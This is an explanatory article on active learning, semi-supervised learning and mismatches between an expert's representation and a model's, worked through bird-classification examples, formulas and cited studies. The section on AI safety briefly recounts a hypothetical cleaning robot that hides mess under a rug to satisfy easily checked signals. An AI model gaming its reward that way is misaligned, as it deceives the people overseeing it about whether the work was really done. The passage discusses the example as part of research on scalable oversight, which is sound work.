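# Active and semi-supervised learning from human experts, and the effects of mismatched representations

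## How experts train models when labels are scarce

Most machine learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. When labelling requires an expert, such as a radiologist or a trained linguist, there are rarely enough of these examples. Active learning and semi-supervised learning are two long-established responses to the shortage. In active learning, the model selects which items the expert labels. In semi-supervised learning, the model trains on a few items the expert has labelled and many unlabelled ones. Researchers often combine these methods with other kinds of feedback, in which the expert judges which items resemble each other, or corrects the model and explains the correction.

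In all of these methods, a model learns from the judgments of a person who represents the same items differently. A person looking at a photograph of a bird sees a beak, but the model uses numerical features that its designers chose or that it learned in earlier training, and these may not capture the beak. An expert's correct answers can therefore fail to improve the model, or even make it worse.

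### Labels, features and fitting

A labelled example is an item together with the answer a model should give for it. Suppose an ornithologist wants a program to sort a large collection of bird photographs as she does, by beak shape, into stout and slender. A photograph she has marked "stout" is a labelled example, and the photographs she has not yet looked at are unlabelled data.

The program needs features, which are properties written as numbers. The simple model in this example uses colour, on a scale from 0 (dull brown) to 1 (bright yellow), and body length in centimetres. A brown bird 15 centimetres long becomes the point (0.1, 15) on a graph. The points for all the photographs, together with the distances between them, form the model's representation of the collection. Modern systems use hundreds or thousands of features and usually learn them from data, but each item is still a point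 in a space of features.

A learner also needs a supply of candidate rules, called its hypothesis class. For the bird model, take the straight lines: every point on one side of the line gets the label "stout", every point on the other side "slender". A few numbers, the parameters, fix where a line lies. Training is a search through the lines for the one that agrees best with the ornithologist's labels. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the search like this:

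$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is an item's features, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labelled examples. The parameters $\theta$ determine one rule for predicting $y$ from $x$, and $\Theta$ is the set of all allowed parameter settings. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the rule's prediction for $x$ is from $y$. Training selects the rule with the smallest total loss over the dataset.

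The collection might also include a house sparrow and a dunnock, both brownish birds about 15 centimetres long. The ornithologist correctly gives them different labels because the sparrow has a stout beak and the dunnock a slender one. The model's representation omits beak shape, so the two birds are practically the same point and no line or curve can separate them. Labelling a thousand more sparrows and dunnocks would not help, because their beak shapes would be missing too. The model may still do tolerably well on the whole collection if beak shape correlates with colour or size in most of the other birds.

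### Why expert labels are scarce

People flag spam and rate films for their own reasons, which gives learning systems free labels. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, last updated in 2010, Settles contrasts these with labels that take real work to produce. Marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Finding the people, organisations and relations in a simple newswire story can take half an hour, and doing the same for genes and diseases usually requires a biologist with a doctorate. The unlabelled recordings and articles cost almost nothing to collect.

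Expertise is still expensive, even with large language models. In 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists to help train AI systems, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mercor, a company that places experts with AI laboratories, puts its average pay at $111 an hour, against $31 for AI trainers in general, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor's chief executive also claims that the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as it can supply, though he has an obvious interest in demand being high.

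Labelling takes time as well as money. Chen and colleagues point out that lawyers and regulators may not have time to label as much data as deep learning requires. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that active learning assumes people are content to act as efficient labelling machines, when experts know a good deal that a label can't express.

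### Four kinds of feedback, and what each one changes

Chen and colleagues sort expert feedback by whether the resulting update changes the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ or the parameter space $\Theta$. They also distinguish feedback about particular items ("this bird has a stout beak") from feedback about the domain as a whole ("size has nothing to do with it"). Their taxonomy covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and assumes that a practitioner turns the expert's remarks into one of these updates.

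In active learning, the model puts queries to an expert, often called an oracle in the literature. A query is usually a request for a label. The model trains on the data it has, queries the items whose labels look most informative, adds the answers to the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and trains again. Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points drawn from two overlapping groups. A straight-line classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points, and 90% when the 30 points were chosen near its own boundary, where it was least certain. A straight line separates the groups well in the two-dimensional space used here, so the representation is already a good one. That may not be true of the bird model, whose uncertainty is about colour and size.

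In semi-supervised learning, the expert labels a handful of items and an algorithm learns from both these and the unlabelled rest. According to lecture notes from UT Dallas, unlabelled data can help if one assumes something about the process that produced the data. One such assumption is that points in the same cluster share a label. If the bird photographs form two clusters, two labels could then be enough to label thousands of photographs, but the results would be right only if the clusters follow beak shape. Chen and colleagues also count the use of unlabelled data as a dataset update, though their example starts from a general rule. An expert states that everyone under 18 should get a negative label, and the practitioner writes a function that applies the rule to the unlabelled records.

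Judgments of similarity change the distance measure. The ornithologist might say that two photographs belong together (a must-link constraint), that they do not (a cannot-link constraint), or that bird A is more like bird B than like bird C (a triplet comparison). Metric learning fits a distance to such statements. In the bird model the distance between two photographs could be

$$d = \sqrt{w_c\,(\text{difference in colour})^2 + w_s\,(\text{difference in size})^2}$$

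and the algorithm would adjust the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ until the pairs she put together lie close and the others lie far apart. It cannot do much for the sparrow and the dunnock, since both differences are near zero whatever the weights. The taxonomy has no separate place for distance measures. Chen and colleagues list metric learning under the loss, because the practitioner adds the learned measure to the loss as an extra term. Among their examples are systems that learn a standard of fairness from experts who say, pair by pair, whether two individuals should receive the same treatment.

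Examples with explanations can change the loss or the features. Suppose the model labels a heron "stout" because herons are large. The ornithologist corrects the label and adds that size was the wrong reason. A practitioner can turn the reason into a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ and train on $\mathcal{L} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Chen and colleagues describe such penalties that grow as the model's feature attributions, scores for how much each feature contributed to an answer, depart from the ones the expert specified. If the ornithologist also gives the right reason, beak depth, a practitioner can measure it and add it as a third feature. The points then lie in a three-dimensional space instead of a plane, and a flat surface can separate the sparrow from the dunnock. Chen and colleagues count this as a change to the parameter space, from $\mathbb{R}^2$ to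 $\mathbb{R}^3$, and recommend it when the original space is too poor to fit the data.

Practitioners can often act on the same remark in more than one of these ways. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The practitioner can add or remove data points, penalise models that break the rule, or search only among models that obey it. Only a new feature can separate the sparrow from the dunnock, because their points coincide under the existing features and new labels or penalties don't change that. The distinction is less clear for a neural network that learns its own features, because changing its data or loss can also change its representation. That may be why Chen and colleagues classify work on constraining a model's internal representation under the loss as well.

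The form of the question limits what the expert can convey. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues group the ways people teach machines into showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. They use the example of a robot that restocks shelves. If the robot offers two equally bad grasps of an object and asks which is better, the teacher cannot describe a good one. An ornithologist who may only answer "stout" or "slender" is similarly limited, because neither word indicates where the model should look.

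### Why AI safety researchers took up these methods

Scarce labels are also a safety problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for practical safety research, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would still please her after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training run. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether she seems happy or whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of governing a large amount of machine behaviour with a much smaller amount of careful human judgment.

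*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward for what it did. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward for only a small fraction of its attempts, although every attempt still counts in the final evaluation. In the active version, the agent can request the reward for the attempts where seeing it would teach the most. A system might also train a second model to predict the reward and use the predictions where the reward is missing, much like the reward models that developers now train on human preferences. The paper suggested experiments for this proposal but reported no results from them. The simplest was to reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts at an easy control task, such as balancing a pole, and check whether the agent learned nearly as fast as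 it did when it saw every reward.

About half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) repeated much of this. The institute is a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Its document borrows heavily and openly from the 2016 agenda, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds an entry on "implicit human concepts", which suggests that AI systems might need to organise the world in a way similar to people, and raises the question of how learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations. The document covers learning from limited human feedback under a separate heading.

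*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for work on scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate easily. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's competence. Its method combines scarce ordinary labels with plentiful complementary labels, which only rule an answer out. A specialist who cannot name the right answer can often still say that it falls outside her field.

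Companies also use selected expert labels in routine safety work. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains language models to detect advertisements that break its policies. A model first labels a large set of advertisements. Human experts then label pairs that lie close together in the model's representation but received opposite labels. Krause and Chang compared models trained on fewer than 500 of these expert-labelled examples with models trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, switching from crowdworker to expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier of two tasks and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one.

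The comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing the right advertisements to label, because the experts were also more consistent than the crowdworkers and their set held a far larger share of ones that broke policy. A smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed far fewer labels when they came from experts but was not noticeably more accurate. It scored 0.25 with the expert labels and 0.24 with the crowd's on the easier task, and 0.13 with either on the harder one. Krause and Chang do not explain why better judgments did not improve its accuracy.

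## What it means for a person and a model to represent things differently

Krause and Chang's smaller model was no more accurate with expert labels than with crowdworkers' labels. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that its representation lacked the information the experts based their labels on. We need a precise definition of mismatch to work out when that can happen.

### When no rule can match the expert

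Let $x$ be an item, such as a photograph. The expert's representation is a function $h$ that turns the photograph into the properties she notices. Her label is $f(h(x))$, where $f$ is her rule for getting from those properties to an answer. The model has its own function $m$, which turns the same photograph into a colour and a size, and it can only learn rules of the form $g(m(x))$. A representation mismatch is any difference between $h$ and $m$, either in the features or in the distances between items. Some mismatches leave the model able to match every label and others don't. A rule $g$ that matches all of the expert's labels exists exactly when, for every pair of items $x$ and $x'$,

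$$m(x) = m(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(h(x)) = f(h(x')).$$

For $g$ to be right about every item, items at the same point must have the same label. The sparrow and the dunnock have different labels but share a point, and $g$ receives only that point, so it is wrong about one of them. If the items at each point share a label, $g$ can return that label. Meek (2016) uses this argument in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example.

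The condition lets $g$ be any function, but a learner restricted to straight-line boundaries can fail even if every item has its own point. Suppose that small brown birds and large yellow birds belong to one group, and large brown birds and small yellow birds to another. On a graph of colour and size, the four combinations are the corners of a rectangle and each group occupies a diagonal, so no straight line can separate them, though a curved boundary could. Meek counts this failure as a representation error, along with what he calls feature blindness, where no available feature distinguishes the objects. Both are cases of misspecification, because no rule in the hypothesis class matches the expert's answers.

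Suppose ten photographs have identical colour and size, and the ornithologist correctly labels seven of them "finch" and three "warbler". Any fixed rule based on colour and size gives all ten the same answer, so it makes three mistakes if the answer is "finch" and seven if it is "warbler". A rule that guesses "finch" with probability $p$ and "warbler" otherwise makes $3p + 7(1-p) = 7 - 4p$ mistakes on average. The minimum is three, at $p = 1$, so guessing does no better than always answering "finch".

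More labels do not lower this floor. If there were 1,000 photographs at the same point in the same proportions, the best rule would get 300 of them wrong. The extra labels would give a better estimate of the proportions, so the model could report a 70% chance of "finch" with more confidence, but it still couldn't pick out the warblers. For a whole collection, the smallest possible number of errors is

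$$\sum_{z} \left( n_z - \max_y n_{z,y} \right)$$

where $n_z$ is the number of items at point $z$ and $n_{z,y}$ is the number of those with label $y$.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more samples to reduce the epistemic part and measuring more features per sample to reduce the aleatoric part. In an illustration from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), two classes overlap on one feature and separate completely once a second is added. Beak depth would do the same for the ten birds. But fitting a rule in a larger space takes more data, and an extra feature can also make individual cases less certain. In an example from *JUCAL*, a property looks almost certain not to sell until the model is also given its location, a Park Avenue penthouse,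 which moves the chance of a sale closer to even.

*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) raises the question of whether aleatoric uncertainty is absolute or relative to the chosen features. For the ten birds, it is clearly relative. The labels seem random, with seven-to-three odds, to someone who sees only colour and size, but they are fully predictable to someone who can also see the beaks.

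### Four kinds of mismatch

The ten birds are an example of a missing feature. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same problem in the records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients, combines eight characteristics, including blood pressure and pulse, and uses a ninth, sex, to interpret the haemoglobin level. It doesn't include the use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a physician can ask about.

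Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, then swapped the physicians' admit-or-discharge decisions within each pair. If the physicians were using only those inputs, a swap should be as likely to fix a mistake as to cause one. Of the swaps that made a difference, 42 made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. The physicians were evidently using something else, although the test can't identify what.

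The experts' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60%. The rule caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the experts. So an expert can have information that a model lacks and still be less accurate overall than the model.

The score also has coarser categories than a physician does. It reduces pulse to two values and systolic blood pressure to a three-point scale, so patients with different readings can end up at the same point. This could account for part of the physicians' advantage, though Alur and colleagues report similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways. Coarser categories in the model can produce an error floor because items with different labels may share a point, but finer categories cannot. If the model has separate points for twelve species of finch and an ornithologist calls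 them all "finch", a rule that matches her labels still exists, though she may have to label several species before the model groups them.

A person and a model can also use the same features but weight them differently. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, using simulated judges and pictures of fictional insects. Head size and body size determine an insect's species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. Each judge measures distance with a weighted formula like the bird model's, extended to these four features. Giving each insect the label of its nearest neighbour was 100% accurate when the weights were equal, but 50% accurate, no better than chance, when all the weight was on tail length and texture. Giving a feature zero weight has the same effect as leaving it out. If the weight is small but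 positive, the items stay at different points and a rule matching every label exists, but the learner may need many more labels to find it.

Finally, the expert may give feedback that has no counterpart in the model's inputs. An ornithologist might circle a beak or write "bill too heavy for a warbler", but a model whose only inputs are colour and size cannot represent either. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives the example of a physician's free-form notes, which can contain information missing from the tabular health records a model uses. Using the notes requires a learning algorithm that can handle text.

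A robot with the wrong features built in may similarly misinterpret a person's guidance, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. They describe a robot making coffee for someone who cares about the flavour, the angle of the cup and its distance from obstacles. If she corrects the angle and the robot has no feature for it, the robot might attribute the correction to distance and learn the wrong preference.

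### Telling mismatch from noise, error and disagreement

Theoretical work on active learning usually assumed a reliable oracle. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, point out that labels from real people introduce bias and inconsistency. These problems are separate from mismatch, since the model cannot avoid some errors on the ten birds even though the ornithologist is always right. All three are easy to confuse in practice because each can produce conflicting labels for items that look the same to the model.

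*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes label noise as a gap between the label a person reports and what she really thinks, with causes such as inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions. Asking the same person again is a way to test for it. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the six annotators who had labelled the most images relabelled some of them five months later. The rank correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.788, where 1 would mean the same ordering both times. This was higher than the correlation between different annotators, so some of the variation was noise within one person and some came from differences between people.

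Asking the same question repeatedly averages out random errors. If an ornithologist gives the wrong label one time in ten, independently each time, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with the ten birds, because she would give the same seven "finch" and three "warbler" labels again.

It does not remove an expert's settled mistakes either. If she learned the wrong name for a species, she will keep using it until a second expert disagrees or something makes her look again. Meek shows that an algorithm cannot in general distinguish a wrong label from a missing feature, because either could explain two conflicting examples. He suggests showing the teacher the smallest set of examples that produces an error. This set has at most two examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier and at most four for a linear rule on two features. If the ornithologist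 sees the sparrow and the dunnock side by side, she can either correct a label or explain that the beaks differ, which identifies the missing feature.

Disagreement between experts is harder to interpret. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls it noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, then checked their own answers, and then each other's. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-check and to 0.69 after the peer check, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the original differences were therefore errors, but items still had an average of 1.28 different labels after both checks.

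In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from the stable tendencies of individual annotators and from particular pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed. Such stable disagreement may arise because two people represent the same thing differently, as when one ornithologist identifies birds by their beaks and another by their plumage.

Methods that correct for unreliable annotators can hide this. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) work with preference data, in which several people choose the better of two chatbot responses. They object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Their method infers the most likely true preference for each comparison, estimates how reliably each annotator matches it, and gives split votes less weight. This makes sense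 for careless annotators, but an annotator who regularly notices something the others miss could also get a low reliability score. The method would not detect the ten-bird problem, because a panel of competent ornithologists would agree on every photograph.

The signs of a mismatch between expert and model are that the expert gives the same answers when asked again, other experts agree with her, and the model's errors cluster on one attribute. Suppose she finds that nearly all the errors are slender-beaked birds that the model called finches. Random errors would be spread more evenly. This check only works if someone thinks to look at beaks. Meek describes a simpler check to run first, which is to add the misclassified item to the training set with its correct label and retrain. If the model now gets it right, it may only have needed more examples.

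### Measuring how far two representations agree

Researchers cannot inspect an expert's representation directly, so they usually compare distances. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' general scheme, the person and the model receive the same items. Researchers then build a table of pairwise distances for each, using the person's similarity judgments and the points in the model's feature space. The two representations don't need to have the same features, or even the same number of them. Representational alignment is the degree to which the tables agree.

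Four photographs show a brown finch, a brown warbler, a yellow finch and a yellow warbler, and both finches are larger than both warblers. Suppose the ornithologist and the model both compare the birds by colour and size, but she gives more weight to size and the model gives more to colour. The distances they assign between the birds might be as follows.

| Pair | Ornithologist | Model |
|---|---|---|
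| Brown finch, brown warbler | 4 | 3 |
| Yellow finch, yellow warbler | 4 | 3 |
| Brown finch, yellow finch | 3 | 4 |
| Brown warbler, yellow warbler | 3 | 4 |
| Brown finch, yellow warbler | 5 | 5 |
| Brown warbler, yellow finch | 5 | 5 |

One measure is triplet agreement, which is based on comparisons of which of two items is closer to a third. For example, the brown finch is closer to the yellow finch than to the brown warbler by the ornithologist's distances, but not by the model's. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ such comparisons, so four birds give 12. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define alignment as the share of comparisons on which two agents agree. The ornithologist and the model agree on 8 of the 12, where random answers would give about 6. They disagree on the four that compare a bird of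 the same colour with a bird of the same kind.

Another measure is the correlation between the two columns of distances. Both have a mean of 4, so the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - 4)(b_i - 4)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - 4)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - 4)^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{4 \times 4}} = 0.5$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the ornithologist's and the model's distances for pair $i$. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is also 0.5.

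Both measures suggest moderate agreement, but the model could still make many errors with few labels. Suppose the ornithologist labels three of the photographs and the model gives the fourth the label of its nearest neighbour. This fails whichever photograph is left over, because the nearest neighbour is always the bird of the same colour. With the ornithologist's distances, the model would always be right. The model has the features it needs, since a straight line between the larger and smaller birds separates finches from warblers perfectly.

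Many comparisons with people use the THINGS dataset, in which participants see three images of natural objects and pick the odd one out. It contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people about 1,854 images, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024). A model's odd one out is the image left over after researchers pair the two that are closest together in its representation. There is no correct answer, and people agree with each other only 67.22% of the time, which *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats as the highest score to expect from a model. Guessing would score 33%. The choices do not directly give a table of similarities, so researchers first have to fit a representation to them, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023).

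*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) measures odd-one-out accuracy using a network's original distances, and again after a linear transformation of its features. The transformation is fitted to human choices and tested on images held out from the fitting. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish a missing feature from a badly weighted one. If the transformation raises agreement on new images, the network already had relevant information but gave it the wrong weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most vision models in one study had low alignment with people before any transformation, and that a learned linear transformation could narrow the gap.

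Different measures of how similar two representations are can give opposite results. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine a system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another that does the reverse. Regression, which tries to predict one system's activity from the other's, would rate them as identical because they contain the same information. A comparison of pairwise distances would rate them as very dissimilar. Regression comes closer to testing whether a matching rule exists, while pairwise distances are more informative about what a learner will pick up from a few labels.

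A model can be accurate without representing things the way people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare two systems with the same behaviour to two sorting algorithms that produce the same list by different steps. Liu and colleagues show a network that classified butterflies and moths accurately, although people did not find the nearest neighbour it retrieved for a picture similar to that picture.

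### Networks that take in raw pixels or text

A deep network can receive the whole photograph, including the beak, and then nothing is missing as far as the formal condition goes. Two photographs almost never have identical pixels, so a rule that matches every label exists, even if it is only a list of the photographs and their labels, which would be useless for a new photograph.

Raw inputs can also leave things out. Alur and colleagues consider a physician who can tell which of two patients has a collapsed lung even though their chest X-rays are identical. She must have information that isn't in the X-ray, perhaps from examining the patients. Identical X-rays are too rare to test this directly, so they use a weaker condition that depends on which models are available. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and an outcome $Y$, a set of inputs $S$ is indistinguishable if

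$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

Suppose that, among the inputs in a set $S$, no model in the class makes predictions that track the outcome by more than a small amount $\alpha$. If a physician's judgments do track the outcome within $S$, they add information the models can't supply. That information may be absent from the X-ray, or it may be there but too hard for those models to extract. In the X-ray experiments, physicians' judgments could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients.

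In the beak example, the information about beak shape is hard to extract. A network with only a few labels relies heavily on the representation it learned earlier. If that representation puts birds of the same colour close together and barely separates beak shapes, the network may learn mostly about colour from those labels.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths provide evidence that a model's representation affects how well it learns from few labels. They compared 491 vision models trained on the same photograph collection. They measured each model's alignment with people using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, then fitted simple classifiers to its features using between 1 and 80 labelled examples per class. The models most aligned with people did far better at every number of labels. The least aligned models also did better than those in the middle, so a human-like representation is not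 the only kind that works. The comparison is correlational, but the overall pattern held after they adjusted for each model's accuracy on its original training task.

There is less evidence for text. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the representations of leading language models did not match key aspects of how people organise concepts, but those models are now several generations old.

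The objection gets stronger with more labels, because further training can sharpen distinctions that the network represented only weakly before, but experts rarely provide enough labels for this to happen.

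## How a model chooses which examples to ask about

In active learning, the model scores the unlabelled items to choose which ones the expert labels. It computes these scores from the same features it learns with, so a model that represents bird photographs only by colour and size can't consider beaks when it ranks them, even if the expert labels every bird by its beak.

### The query loop

Most systems start with a small set of labelled items, called the seed set, and a large unlabelled pool. They then repeat four steps.

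1. Train the model on the labelled items.
2. Give every item in the pool a score, using a formula called an acquisition function.
3. Ask the expert to label the item with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring items.
4. Move the newly labelled items from the pool to the training set and return to step 1.

The loop stops when the budget for labels runs out. Researchers usually test it by taking a labeled dataset, hiding most of the labels, and revealing each one when the algorithm requests it. They rarely pay an expert to provide labels. Simulating the expert makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but a simulated expert never tires, never declines to answer, and always agrees with the dataset.

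The seed set has to be large enough for the scores to be informative. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on a simulated running robot, using questions about which of two stretches of movement was better. Asking the questions on which a group of models disagreed worked better than asking random ones at every seed size, but the advantage was largest with 50 initial questions. With 25, the models were probably too poorly trained for their disagreements to be useful, and with 100 they were probably good enough without further selection.

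### Scoring uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling queries the items whose labels the model is least sure of. A common measure is entropy:

$$H(y \mid x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log_2 p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$ for item $x$. With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. If the bird model gives one photograph a 90% chance of "stout" and another a 60% chance, their entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, and the ornithologist gets the second photograph.

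Entropy does not distinguish between a model that has seen too few labels and a model whose features don't contain the answer. A committee of models can help. Each member trains on the same labels but starts from different random settings or sees a different random part of the data. For neural networks, a method called dropout takes less computation. It switches off a random part of one network on each pass and treats the results as the predictions of different members.

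One way to measure disagreement is by the variance of the committee's votes. If a fraction $p$ of the members vote for one answer and the rest vote for the other, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when the vote is unanimous and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the vote is evenly split. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses this score.

Votes ignore how sure each member was. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a score that includes this, known as BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It is the expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters $\theta$:

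$$I(y;\theta \mid x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\,p(y \mid x,\theta)\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H\big(p(y \mid x,\theta)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the committee's average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference is large when each member is confident but the predictions conflict. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the method to classifying galaxies by shape, calls this "confident disagreement".

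Suppose a committee has two members, and each gives a probability that the beak is stout.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Photograph B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both photographs, so entropy sampling treats them as equally useful. But the ornithologist's answer about photograph A cannot favour either member, because both gave each label a probability of 0.5. If she says that the bird in photograph B has a stout beak, member 1 becomes nine times as likely to be right as member 2. Uncertainty about which member is right then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits. Entropy mixes the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty described in the previous section, while BALD tries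 to isolate the epistemic part.

### Why batches need variety

Retraining a large network after every answer is slow, so most systems query in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual practice of scoring each item separately and taking the $b$ highest. This can waste most of a batch. If the pool contains 30 nearly identical photographs of one unusual finch, all 30 may score highly, even though labeling one would be enough to classify the rest. *BatchBALD* scores the batch as a whole, so a second copy of the same photograph adds almost nothing to the score.

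Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese introduced in 2018, ignores uncertainty and aims only for coverage. It chooses items so that every photograph in the pool has a labelled one close to it:

$$\min_{S}\; \max_{x \in \text{pool}}\; \min_{s \in S \cup L} d(x, s)$$

Here $L$ is the set of items that already have labels, $S$ is the new batch, and $d$ is distance in the model's representation. The bird model would choose photographs spread across the range of colours and sizes. It would not choose both the sparrow and the dunnock, because the distance between them is nearly zero and a label for one appears to cover the other.

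BADGE, a 2020 method by Ash and colleagues, combines uncertainty with variety. It computes how far the last layer of the network would move if the model's best guess for an item were the correct label. For a two-label model this movement, the gradient, is

$$g = (p - \hat{y})\,z$$

where $z$ is the item's features in the last layer, $p$ is the predicted probability of "stout", and $\hat{y}$ is the best guess, written as 1 for "stout" and 0 for "slender". The factor $p - \hat{y}$ has size 0.5 for a toss-up and 0.05 for a prediction made with 95% confidence, so uncertain items have longer gradients. BADGE then picks a set of long gradients that lie far apart. Their direction depends on $z$, so the variety is still variety in the model's representation, and a batch can be diverse in colour and size while nearly every bird in it has the same kind of beak.

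### How many labels selection can save

Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the model's representation is right. Suppose that all birds below some threshold body length have slender beaks and all birds above it have stout ones. The model must locate the threshold to within a fraction $e$ of the collection. The threshold lies in the gap between the longest bird labelled "slender" and the shortest labelled "stout". With labels for $n$ randomly chosen photographs, this gap is roughly $1/n$ of the collection, so the model needs on the order of $1/e$ labels. If it instead requests a label for the photograph in the middle of the gap each time, every label halves the gap, and about $\log_2(1/e)$ labels are enough. For an error of 1%, that is 7 labels instead of about 100.

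Halving works because each answer rules out every threshold on one side. This no longer holds if no threshold fits all the answers. Suppose 100 photographs are arranged in order of body length. The ornithologist, who judges by beak, would call numbers 1 to 40 slender, 41 to 50 stout, 51 to 55 slender, and 56 to 100 stout. The best single threshold, after number 40, mislabels five photographs.

Suppose the seed set contains number 20 (slender) and number 86 (stout). The model asks about number 53, which is slender, and then considers only cuts above it. It next asks about numbers 69, 61, 57, 55 and 56, and ends with a cut after number 55. That cut gets ten photographs wrong, twice as many as the best one. The cut fits all eight labels the model has collected, so the mistake can't be detected from the training data. This is sampling bias. The labelled photographs are no longer representative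 of the collection, because the model chose them. A large random sample would have included enough of numbers 41 to 50 to favour the better cut.

A more cautious learner could keep asking questions outside the gap, but that uses up labels. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that if the best rule in the hypothesis class has error rate $\nu$, coming within $e$ of it can take on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{e}\right)^2$$

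labels, however cleverly the learner selects them. With $\nu$ at 10% and $e$ at 1%, this is 100 times some constant. The number of random labels a learner needs also grows with $1/e^2$ in this situation. Selection can still reduce the total, but it no longer brings the number of labels down to a logarithm.

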